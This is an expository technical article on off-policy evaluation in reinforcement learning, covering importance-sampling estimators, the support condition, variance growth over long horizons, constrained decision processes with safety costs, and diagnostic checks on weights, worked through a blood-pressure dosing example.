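# Off-policy evaluation when the behaviour and evaluation policies differ greatly, and why safety constraints make it hard

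## What off-policy evaluation estimates and how importance weights work

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and overlaps with causal inference because it estimates what would have happened to the same patients or customers if the new rule had made the decisions. The standard tool is importance weighting, which weights each record by how likely the new rule was to produce it relative to the old one. Under certain conditions, the weighted average is correct in expectation. It can still be badly wrong on any one set of records, especially when the two rules differ greatly, and a safety requirement is a common reason for them to differ.

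### Policies, trajectories and returns

Suppose a doctor at a clinic for high blood pressure sees each patient once a month and either keeps the drug dose the same (action A) or raises it (action B). The *state* is what the doctor knows at that visit, such as the latest reading, the current dose and the patient's age. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each *action* in each state, written $\pi(a\mid s)$. Each decision has a *reward*, which here is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is within the target range a month later and 0 if it is not.

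One patient's record, with its states, actions and rewards in order, is a *trajectory*. The number of decisions in it is the *horizon*, $H$, so six monthly visits make a horizon of six. The *return* is the total reward over the trajectory,

$$G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ the return is just the number of months in range. The *value* of a policy, $V(\pi)$, is the return that it would achieve on average over the clinic's patients.

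The doctors' existing habits are the *behaviour policy*, $\pi_b$, which many papers call the logging policy. Suppose the clinic has drafted a protocol that raises the dose far more readily than the doctors do. This protocol is the *evaluation policy*, $\pi_e$, also called the target policy. Off-policy evaluation estimates $V(\pi_e)$ from trajectories that $\pi_b$ produced.

The obvious alternative is to adopt the protocol for half a year and count the outcomes. People often cannot do that, because running a policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal (Jiang and Li, 2015, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*). Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of choosing advertisements, suggesting medical treatments and setting a student's curriculum, where a bad policy does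 harm before anyone has measured it. Companies that run recommender systems have a milder version of the same problem. They screen candidate policies on historical logs before any live test, because testing a poor candidate live costs money and gives users a worse service (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026).

An estimate of this kind can therefore determine whether a policy is deployed. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a "deployment gate": a narrow interval above the behaviour policy's value favours deployment, while a wide one means the data do not support a confident claim. The same work notes that evaluating one policy is easier than finding the best one, because evaluation needs data only on the situations and actions that policy would encounter, while the search needs data on those the best policy would encounter.

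### From one policy's logs to another policy's value

Write $\tau$ for a whole trajectory. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of patients at their first visit, and $P$ describes the environment, which is how patients' bodies respond to a dose. This is the usual *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action.

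The value of the evaluation policy is a sum over all possible trajectories, each return multiplied by its probability under $\pi_e$. The logs, though, contain trajectories drawn with the probabilities of $\pi_b$. Multiplying and dividing by those probabilities repairs the mismatch:

$$V(\pi_e)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big].$$

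Statisticians call this step a change of measure. It rewrites an average under the evaluation policy $\pi_e$ as an average under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ by multiplying each trajectory's contribution by the *importance weight* $w(\tau)=p_{\pi_e}(\tau)/p_{\pi_b}(\tau)$. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) introduced this classical technique to policy evaluation in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*.

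As it stands the weight looks useless, because nobody at the clinic knows $P$. But $d$ and $P$ appear in the numerator and in the denominator with the same values, since the patients and their bodies are the same whoever chooses the dose. They cancel, and only the policies remain:

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This cancellation is the main attraction of the method. One can evaluate a dosing protocol without any model of blood pressure.

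Importance weighting assumes that the environment is the same under both policies. If the doctors raised the dose partly because a patient looked robust, and nobody recorded that, then the patients who got a higher dose differ from the others in a way that the recorded state misses, and the weights correct for the wrong thing. Agarwal and Kakade (2019) also note in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* that the estimate concerns what would have happened during data collection, and that it predicts the future only if the population and its responses stay the same.

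The weights also require the behaviour policy's probabilities. A website can log these because its own software samples the actions, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each option. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual remedy of estimating $\pi_b$ from the logs and using the estimate instead. Because the weights divide by this estimate, small errors in small probabilities cause large errors in the weights.

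### The support condition

Multiplying and dividing by $p_{\pi_b}(\tau)$ is legitimate only where that probability is above zero. Hence the one condition on the policies that the derivation needs, called *support*, common support or coverage:

$$\pi_e(a\mid s)>0\ \Rightarrow\ \pi_b(a\mid s)>0$$

in every state that the evaluation policy can reach. Every action that the protocol might take must have had some chance of getting into the logs. Precup and colleagues assumed something stronger, that the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability in every state, but nothing goes wrong if the logs lack an action that the evaluation policy would never choose.

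Suppose the protocol moves 30% of patients to a new drug, C, that no doctor at the clinic has prescribed. The weighted average then includes only the other 70% of the protocol's decisions, and it converges to the value the protocol would have if every patient on drug C scored zero. The weights can be used to detect this problem, because their expected value is 0.7 instead of exactly 1, as it would be under the support condition.

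No estimator can recover the missing part from the logs alone. Agarwal and Kakade observe that if the two policies systematically disagree on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases, any estimator will in general have a bias of the order of $\varepsilon$. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes two realistic situations in which this happens. Either new actions have been added since the logging, or the logging policy was deterministic, so that each state appears in the logs with only one action. For example, years of records from a clinic whose doctors always followed a fixed guideline would contain no information about departures from it.

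Support is a weak, yes-or-no condition. A doctor who raises the dose once in a thousand visits satisfies it, but if the protocol would always raise the dose at that visit, the visit's weight is 1,000.

Unbiasedness also requires that the new policy not depend on the trajectories used to evaluate it, as Jiang and Li stress. Teams often derive the new policy from data, and a protocol tuned to the patients who happened to do well will look good on those patients. A simple fix is to split the records, using one part to build the protocol and the other to judge it.

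### Ordinary, per-decision and self-normalised estimates

With $n$ logged trajectories, the derivation leads straight to the *ordinary* importance-sampling estimator, an average of weighted returns:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i .$$

The ordinary importance sampling estimator multiplies every reward in a trajectory by the ratios of all $H$ decisions, including those made after the reward. The later ratios are unnecessary because a decision cannot affect an earlier reward. Suppose the doctors keep the dose with probability 0.8 and raise it with probability 0.2, while the protocol does the reverse. Keeping the dose then has the ratio $0.2/0.8=0.25$, and raising it has the ratio $0.8/0.2=4$. If a patient's doctor kept the dose in January and raised it in February, the ordinary estimator gives both months' rewards the weight $0.25\times4=1$. The January reward should instead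 have the weight 0.25, which is the ratio for the January decision.

The *per-decision* estimator applies this correction throughout. It weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point:

$$\hat V_{\text{PD}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{t}\rho_k^{(i)}\Big)r_t^{(i)} .$$

Dropping the later ratios does not change the expectation, because each of them averages to 1 whatever came before: $\sum_a\pi_b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}=\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)=1$. So the per-decision estimator is unbiased under the same conditions as the ordinary one. It usually has lower variance too, but this is not guaranteed. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that each term of the sum has a variance no larger than its ordinary counterpart. But the terms are correlated, which can make the variance of the whole sum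 larger than that of the ordinary estimator.

The *self-normalised* estimator, which most of the literature calls weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights where the ordinary one divides by the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_{i}w_i\,G_i}{\sum_{i}w_i}.$$

A very large weight now appears in the denominator as well as the numerator, which damps its effect. The estimate is a weighted mean of the logged returns, so it always lies within their range. However, it is biased. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels and the estimate is just that trajectory's return, which is an estimate of the behaviour policy's value. The bias shrinks as the logs grow, and the estimator is consistent, meaning that it converges to the evaluation policy's true value.

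One can combine the two ideas by normalising separately at each decision, dividing the weighted rewards of month $t$ by the sum of the trajectories' weights up to month $t$. Jiang and Li report that researchers regard this version as the most practical point estimator in the importance-sampling family. Precup and colleagues instead divided the whole double sum by the sum of the weights over all months, and described the result as consistent. Without discounting, though, that denominator tends to $nH$ when it should tend to $n$, so their ratio approaches the value per decision rather than that of the whole trajectory.

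### Ten logs, worked through

In a simpler version of the clinic example, each patient visits only once, so a trajectory is one decision and one reward, and the ordinary and per-decision estimators are equal. The policies are unchanged. In a sample of ten records, the doctors' choices match their usual frequencies exactly. Eight patients kept their dose, and four of them reached the target range, for a mean reward of 0.5. The other two had their dose raised, and both reached the range, for a mean reward of 1.

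The plain average of the ten rewards is 0.6, which is an estimate of how well the doctors do. For the protocol,

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{8\times0.25\times0.5+2\times4\times1}{10}=\frac{1+8}{10}=0.9 .$$

The weights sum to $8\times0.25+2\times4=10$, so the self-normalised estimate is also 0.9. If the true success rates are 0.5 and 1, the protocol would achieve $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times1=0.9$, so both estimates are exactly right.

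The two patients whose doses were raised supply eight ninths of the estimate of 0.9. If one of them had missed the target, the estimate would have been 0.5, whereas a miss by one of the successful patients on an unchanged dose would have lowered it only to 0.875. The two estimators agree only because the sample happened to contain exactly two raised doses. The following table shows how the estimates change with the number of raised doses, which also varies by chance, when the mean reward is held at 0.5 for unchanged doses and 1 for raised doses.

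| Raised doses among the ten logs | Chance of this under the doctors' policy | Ordinary estimate | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.68 | 0.96 |

The ordinary estimates average 0.9 over many repetitions, as expected in theory, but only the middle row is close to 0.9, and two rows give success rates above 100%. The self-normalised estimates are plausible but tend to be too low, closer to the doctors' success rate. Most people would prefer this bias to the large scatter of the ordinary estimates.

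For the one-step case, Agarwal and Kakade derive the variance of the ordinary estimator as

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[w^2\sigma^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_b}\big[w\,v\big]\Big),$$

where $v$ is the mean reward of an action in a given state and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the reward around that mean. Both terms grow with the square of the weight. Putting in the clinic's numbers gives a standard error of 0.49 on the estimate of 0.9. Ten patients treated under the protocol itself would give a standard error of about 0.09, so the clinic would need some 27 times as many logs to learn as much from its old records.

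A guaranteed interval is wider still. Agarwal and Kakade's simplest bound uses only the largest weight, $w_{\max}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the error is at most $w_{\max}\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. With a largest weight of 4 and ten logs, the 95% guarantee is plus or minus 1.72, even though the quantity being estimated must lie between 0 and 1. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.1 takes nearly 3,000 logs. These figures are for one decision. Ratios multiply along a trajectory, so the spread of the weights typically grows very quickly with the horizon.

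The estimates can also depend heavily on knowing the behaviour policy. If an analyst believed that the doctors raise the dose with probability 0.1, when the true probability is 0.2, the ratio for a raised dose would become 8. From the same ten records, the ordinary estimate would then be 1.69 and the self-normalised estimate 0.95.

Precup and colleagues tested these estimators on a gap of the same size. They built 100 random decision processes, each with 100 states and two actions, and evaluated a policy that took the first action 80% of the time. The data came from a policy that took the first action either 50% or 20% of the time. The ordinary estimator converged slowly and had high variance over as many as 1,000 trajectories, and the self-normalised one did much better. The per-decision estimator was fairly efficient in the long run with data from the 50% policy, but slow with data from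 the 20% policy. Their normalised per-decision version did poorly in both settings, which surprised them and may be partly due to the denominator described above. These were small artificial problems with a single initial state and known action probabilities, so the ranking of the estimators is a better guide to other problems than the size of their errors.

### Reward, cost and two kinds of safety rule

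Raising the dose of a blood-pressure drug has a known danger: pressure can drop too far, and the patient faints. A clinic will not trade falls against good readings at any rate of exchange, so it makes sense to keep a separate account of them. A *constrained Markov decision process* does this. It is an ordinary decision process with a second quantity, the *cost*, attached to each state and action, and a *cost limit*. Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, state the resulting problem for several costs $C_k$ with limits $\hat c_k$:

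$$\max_\pi V_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{C_k}(\pi)\le\hat c_k\ \text{ for every }k,$$

where $V_R$ is the expected long-term reward and $V_{C_k}$ the expected long-term cost of kind $k$. For the clinic, cost could be 1 for each fall, and the limit 0.05 falls per patient.

An expected cost has the same mathematical form as an expected return, so every estimator above applies to it with costs in place of rewards. Lee and colleagues point out that someone choosing between policies can tolerate errors in the reward estimates as long as the policies are still ranked correctly. A cost estimate is compared with a fixed limit, so the size of the error matters. If the one fall in the ten logs happened to a patient whose dose the doctor had left unchanged, the protocol's estimated cost is 0.025, which is within the limit. If it happened to a patient on a raised dose, the estimate is 0.4, eight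 times the limit.

A limit on expected harm doesn't determine how that harm is distributed across trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example with two actions. One brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage and can be repeated indefinitely, and the other ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy always takes the harmful action five times and then stops. If only the *expected* damage must stay within 5, the best policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average five units of damage, but under the second, a sixth of the episodes have none, about a third have more than five units, and one in fifteen has fifteen or more.

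Researchers in safe reinforcement learning use both kinds of constraint, and several in between. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven formulations in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* and divide them into those that control an average and those that must hold with probability one. The second group is stricter and usually gives more safety but less reward.

A limit on an average can still give some protection to individual trajectories. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so holding that expected number to 0.01 guarantees that no more than 1% of trajectories enter one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a cost function on this relation and notes in its appendix that the converse does not hold. For example, a policy that enters an unsafe state in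 1% of trajectories and stays unsafe for ten steps each time has an expected count of 0.1, so it meets the 1% limit on the probability but exceeds the 0.01 limit on the expected count.

Some safety requirements restrict actions directly, such as a rule against raising the dose when the last systolic reading was below 110. This rule sets $\pi_e(\text{B}\mid s)=0$ in those states, so anyone can confirm that the protocol obeys it by reading the protocol, without logs. A limit on expected falls, or a requirement that no patient ever falls, can't be checked this way because it depends on how patients respond. Even for a rule on actions, logs are needed to estimate how following it affects the return and any remaining harm. The probability removed from raising the dose must be moved to some other action, usually with an action mask, and this changes the importance weights.

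## Measuring how far the evaluation policy is from the logged data

Any difference between the two policies, whether or not a safety rule causes it, makes the importance weights vary around their mean, which is 1 under the support condition. If all the weights were close to 1, the logs would be nearly as good as data from the evaluation policy itself. The variance of the weights measures how far the logs fall short of such data.

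### The variance of the weight

Write $p_b(\tau)$ and $p_e(\tau)$ for the probability of a trajectory under the behaviour policy and the evaluation policy. Because the mean weight is 1,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_b}(w)=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\Big(\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}-1\Big)^2=\sum_\tau\frac{\big(p_e(\tau)-p_b(\tau)\big)^2}{p_b(\tau)}=\sum_\tau\frac{p_e(\tau)^2}{p_b(\tau)}-1 .$$

The sum of squared differences divided by $p_b$ is the *chi-square divergence* of $p_e$ from $p_b$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It equals the second moment of the weight minus 1, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2] - 1$, which is the easiest form to calculate. Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, which studies algorithms that improve a policy with trajectories from an earlier one. Roughly, $n$ logged trajectories are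 equivalent to $n/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]$ trajectories from the evaluation policy.

The measure is asymmetric because it divides by $p_b$. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions and the evaluation policy takes the first 99% of the time. The second moment for one decision is then 1.96. If the policies swap roles, it is 25, because half of the evaluation policy's choices now fall on an action that appears in only 1% of logged decisions.

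With continuous actions, such as a dose in milligrams, the variance can be infinite even when the support condition holds. Paczolay and colleagues give the example of two policies that draw the action from normal distributions with the same mean. Their formula gives a second moment of 3.6 when the evaluation policy's standard deviation is 1.4 times the behaviour policy's, and an infinite second moment when it is $\sqrt2$ (about 1.414) times or more.

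### Growth with the horizon

If the decisions are independent and the two policies have the same action probabilities each time, the expected product of the squared ratios is the product of their expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[w^2]=\Big(\sum_a\frac{\pi_e(a)^2}{\pi_b(a)}\Big)^{H}.$$

If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the evaluation policy with probabilities (0.9, 0.1), the ratio is 1.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. The second moment of the ratio for one decision is then $0.5\times1.8^2+0.5\times0.2^2=1.64$, so 100 logged decisions still give about as much information as 61 sampled from the evaluation policy. But over 20 decisions the second moment is $1.64^{20}$, or about 19,800, so it takes about 20,000 logged trajectories to give as much information as one sampled from the evaluation policy.

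In this example the weight depends only on how many of the 20 decisions went to the first action, so a short table covers every possible trajectory.

| First actions out of 20 | Weight | Share of logged trajectories | Share of the evaluation policy's trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 127,482 | 1 in 1,050,000 | 12% |
| 19 | 14,165 | 1 in 52,000 | 27% |
| 18 | 1,574 | 1 in 5,500 | 29% |
| 17 | 175 | 1 in 920 | 19% |
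| 16 | 19 | 1 in 216 | 9% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 1 in 68 | 3% |
| 14 or fewer | 0.24 or less | 98% | 1% |

Under the evaluation policy, two thirds of trajectories would contain the first action at least 18 times, but only one in 5,000 logged trajectories does. A typical logged trajectory, with ten of each action, has a weight of 0.00004. The estimator is unbiased only because it gives a weight of 127,482 to a trajectory that occurs once in a million logged trajectories.

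*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon", after the curse of dimensionality in dynamic programming. The logarithm of the weight is a sum of $H$ terms, so for long trajectories it is roughly normal and the weight is roughly log-normal, as *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) points out. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, prove that in problems with states too, the weight of a logged trajectory goes to zero with probability one as the horizon grows, at a rate of about $e^{-cH}$, although its expected value stays at 1. The constant $c$ is the average of $\ln(\pi_b/\pi_e)$ over the logged decisions, about 0.51 in the example.

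They also prove that the variance of the ordinary estimator eventually grows at least exponentially with the horizon. The proof assumes that the states and actions under the behaviour policy settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start, and that the logarithms of the ratios are bounded. The variance of the per-decision estimator grows in the same way if the discount factor is close to 1 and the rewards do not shrink towards zero. It grows only polynomially if the discount factor times the largest possible ratio is at most 1. If that ratio is 1.8, the discount factor must be about 0.56 or less, so a reward one month later counts for at most slightly more than half as much as an immediate one.

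Exponential growth also means that a small gap at each step can become a large gap overall. An evaluation policy with probabilities (0.55, 0.45) is almost the same as an even split, and its second moment for one decision is only 1.01. After 100 decisions the second moment is 2.7, and after 1,000 it is about 21,000, slightly worse than the (0.9, 0.1) policy over 20 decisions. If the divergence for one decision is a small number $x$, the second moment over the trajectory is about $e^{Hx}$, so doubling the horizon without increasing the second moment requires halving the divergence per decision. Two policies can therefore be within five percentage points of each other at every visit and still be far apart over the whole trajectory.

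In most problems the ratios depend on the state, and the formula becomes a pair of bounds. If the second moment for one decision is between $m$ and $M$ in every state, the second moment for the trajectory is between $m^H$ and $M^H$. A decision on which the policies agree contributes a factor of 1, so the exponent that matters is the number of disagreements, which can be far below the horizon. If the (0.9, 0.1) policy departed from the behaviour policy at only three of the 20 visits, the second moment would be $1.64^3$, or 4.4. In the blood-pressure clinic, the protocol and the doctors disagree at every visit, so the second moment is 3.25 per visit and nearly 1,200 over the six visits.

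### How many trajectories importance sampling needs

The variance may exaggerate the difficulty. As *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains, second moments are sensitive to outliers, so rare and very large weights dominate them. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* dampens those outliers by averaging the logarithm of the weight over the evaluation policy's trajectories:

$$L=\sum_\tau p_e(\tau)\ln\frac{p_e(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[\ln w].$$

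Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that a sample of roughly $e^L$ is both necessary and sufficient. On the sufficient side, if $n=e^{L+t}$, the expected absolute error of the ordinary estimator is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_e}[G^2]}\;\Big(e^{-t/4}+2\sqrt{P_{\pi_e}\big(\ln w>L+t/2\big)}\Big).$$

To show that roughly $e^L$ trajectories are necessary, they consider a return that equals 1 on every trajectory. With $n=e^{L-t}$ trajectories and a large $t$, the ordinary estimate is very probably well below 1. They prove a similar pair of results for the self-normalised estimator, with a different worst-case return. The theorems assume the support condition, independent trajectories and a return with a finite mean square. The necessary and sufficient sample sizes roughly agree only if $\ln w$ stays close to its average $L$ under the evaluation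 policy, which is common when the weight is a product of many factors.

For the (0.9, 0.1) policy, the divergence is 0.368 per decision and 7.36 over 20 decisions, which gives a sample size of about 1,600. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, because the standard deviation of $\ln w$ is 2.9, a factor of 19 in either direction. Under the theory, the threshold could be anywhere between about 80 and 30,000 logs. The table above gives a better idea of what 1,600 logs would achieve. Trajectories that choose the first action 19 or 20 times make up 39% of the evaluation policy's behaviour, and the chance that 1,600 logs contain even one of them is about 3%. Estimation starts to become possible at around 1,600 logs, but a standard error of 10% on a constant return requires about two million.

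The upper bound is also not meant for planning. Getting the term $e^{-t/4}$ down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times $e^L$ trajectories, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find bounds tight enough for practitioners. The theory is more useful for comparing pairs of policies and for explaining why an estimate can be good even when the variance is infinite. $e^L$ is at most the second moment of the weight, and can be arbitrarily far below it. For the two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, the second moment is infinite and $e^L$ is 1.17. A moderate sample will usually give a good estimate in that case, even though the expected squared error is infinite.

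Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, have since replaced the approximate threshold with an exact condition. They study a series of problems that become harder as the sample grows. Applied to the average weight, their condition is that the estimate converges if and only if $w/n$ tends to zero for a trajectory drawn from the *evaluation* policy. In other words, the number of logs must be much larger than the weights of the evaluation policy's trajectories. In the example, 12% of those trajectories have a weight of 127,482, so a reliable estimate needs several times that many logs. A fixed multiple of $e^L$ logs is not enough as the horizon grows, because $\ln w$ fluctuates by an amount of order $\sqrt H$.

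Both papers also consider rare events, which matter for safety costs. Estimating the probability of a rare harm to within a given percentage of its true value depends on the divergence between the logs and the subset of the evaluation policy's trajectories in which the harm occurs. If a harm occurs in 1% of trajectories regardless of the actions, using this divergence multiplies the threshold by 100.

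*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from a family of divergences, without assuming that the sample size tends to infinity. The asymmetric Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences give sharper conditions than symmetric measures such as total variation.

### What no estimator can avoid

All of this concerns importance weighting. Another method might need less logged data, but whether such a method can exist depends on what the analyst can assume about the environment.

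For a single decision there is little room for improvement. In *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2021) assume a known behaviour policy, a finite number of actions and rewards between 0 and $r_{\max}$. They prove that, with a large enough sample, the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is at least a constant times $r_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]/n$. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) earlier gave a similar bound for rewards with limits on their means and variances. In smaller samples, some actions have ratios so high that Ma and colleagues call the logs on them "essentially useless". An estimator that scores those actions as zero does as well as any other, up to a constant factor. If the behaviour policy is unknown, the unavoidable error is larger, in the worst case by a factor of roughly the number of actions that the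 evaluation policy may take.

The bound extends to long trajectories if nothing connects one step with the next. When the outcome may depend arbitrarily on the whole sequence of 20 actions, the problem amounts to a single decision with about a million possible actions, one for each sequence. No method can then remove the error that results from the second moment of 19,800.

The analyst can usually assume more than that. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) derives the smallest achievable error for discounted returns over an unlimited horizon. If the future may depend on the entire history, evaluation is feasible in general only when the largest possible trajectory weight grows more slowly than $\gamma^{-t}$. For a ratio of 1.8, this again requires a discount factor below 0.56. If the process is Markov and its rules don't change over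 time, the error shrinks as the total number of logged decisions grows, and a single long trajectory can be enough. That result requires that the effect of the starting state fade over time and that the *state-distribution ratio* be bounded. This ratio is how many times more often a state occurs under the evaluation policy than in the logged data.

In *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Yin and Wang (2020) report a lower bound of order $H^2/n$ on the mean squared error when the states and actions are finite and the horizon $H$ is fixed. They also construct an estimator that attains this bound as the number of logged episodes $n$ grows. The error therefore need not grow exponentially with the horizon. If each reward in the 20-step example depended only on the action just taken, an analyst could evaluate each step separately, and the mean squared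 importance weight would be 1.64 instead of 19,800.

Markov structure helps much less if the logs do not record the state. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, builds a small problem in which an agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it can continue, or pass through a gate that puts it in a particular corridor. Only the final reward depends on the corridor, averaging 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. The evaluation policy always continues, so its value is either 1/4 or 3/4, depending on which corridor the first "continue" leads to. This is unknown, and any logged episode that includes a gate gives no evidence about it.

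The logging policy, which depends on the agent's earlier actions, takes every action at least a sixth of the time. Even so, the share of episodes without a gate shrinks by a third with each extra step, and at a horizon of 24 it is about one in 22,000. The number of episodes that any estimator needs grows in proportion to $(3/2)^H$. The best possible estimator, with full knowledge of both candidate environments, needs 43 episodes at a horizon of 4 and 143,982 at a horizon of 24 to be right 90% of the time. Seven episodes from the evaluation policy would be enough at any horizon. Jajoo designed this as a worst case, and it does not represent typical navigation tasks. It is relevant in practice to hospital and clinic records, because clinicians often react to things the database doesn't record.

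A better-known exponential bound applies to finding a good policy, not to evaluating an existing protocol. *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that, even with the best logging policy that could be fixed in advance, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best may take on the order of $A^{\min(S-1,H)}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions and $S$ the number of states.

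### Five checks on the weights

An analyst with real logs rarely knows these divergences, because they depend on the environment as well as on the policies, but the analyst does have the weights. The 20-step example shows what the weights look like when the policies are too far apart. In 1,000 logged trajectories, the expected counts, rounded to whole numbers, are zero with 18 or more first actions, one with 17, five with 16, 15 with 15 and 37 with 14.

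The first step is to check for unsupported actions, because no later check can make up for them. This means listing, for each logged state, the actions the evaluation policy might take and looking up how often the behaviour policy took them. The list has to start from the evaluation policy because weights exist only for logged actions, so a missing action never shows up as an infinite weight. A fitted model of the behaviour policy can hide the gap by giving a small positive probability to something no doctor ever did, so it is worth counting the actual cases as well. This check covers only the states in the logs and only one decision at a time, and every action in Jajoo's corridors passes it.

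The second check is a histogram of the weights on a logarithmic scale, since on an ordinary scale nearly all of them would fall in one bar at zero. In the sample of 1,000, 94% of the weights are below 0.03 and the largest is 175. A histogram shows only the weights that have been sampled, and here the missing ones matter most because two thirds of the evaluation policy's trajectories would have a weight of 1,574 or more. When both policies are known, it helps to compare the largest observed weight with the largest possible one, which here is 127,482.

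The third measure is the largest weight's share of the total. In the sample it is 55%, so more than half of a self-normalised estimate would come from one trajectory. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend using the expected value of this share instead of a more common test, which is to estimate the variance of the estimate from the same data and stop sampling when it is small. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every pair of distributions, at which the variance test will very probably pass. This makes the test invalid, because the sample size required for importance sampling depends on the pair of distributions and has no upper limit. The sample size in the proof is impractically large, but the test also fails at ordinary sizes. In an example equivalent to 100 decisions with action probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small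 for samples of up to a million, wrongly indicating convergence.

A small share is necessary for a good estimate but does not guarantee one. In a counterexample from the same paper, the logging distribution is uniform over $N$ outcomes, and the evaluation distribution puts about half of its probability on one of them. Until that outcome is sampled, every weight is 1/2, so no weight stands out and the effective sample size is at its maximum.

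The fourth check, the mean weight, would reveal this case because it would be 0.5 when it should be near 1. In the sample of 1,000 logs it is 0.32. A mean far from 1 points to missing trajectories, unsupported actions or wrong behaviour probabilities. The self-normalised estimator divides the mean out, so analysts who use it need to check the mean separately. How close to 1 the mean should be depends on the spread of the weights. For ten logs from the clinic's single-visit example, the standard error of the mean weight is 0.47, so a mean of 0.6 would not be a concern. The check is also less informative if the analyst estimated the behaviour policy by counting actions in the same logs. The mean weight for a single decision is then exactly 1 by construction, however few cases each count includes, as long as every action that the evaluation policy may take has been logged in every state.

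Last comes the effective sample size, usually by a formula named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the clinic's ten logs, with eight weights of 0.25 and two of 4, the formula gives $10^2/32.5=3.1$. Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot*, used this formula at Microsoft and found that the effective sample size could be very low even for single decisions. Their example is a system with 20 possible actions that takes its preferred one 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. For a new policy that agrees with it on half of the cases and acts randomly on the rest, they put the effective sample size at 1% of the logs. This figure fits a policy that settles on one arbitrary action in each case where the two disagree, since the logging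 system takes that action with probability 0.005, which gives it a weight of 200.

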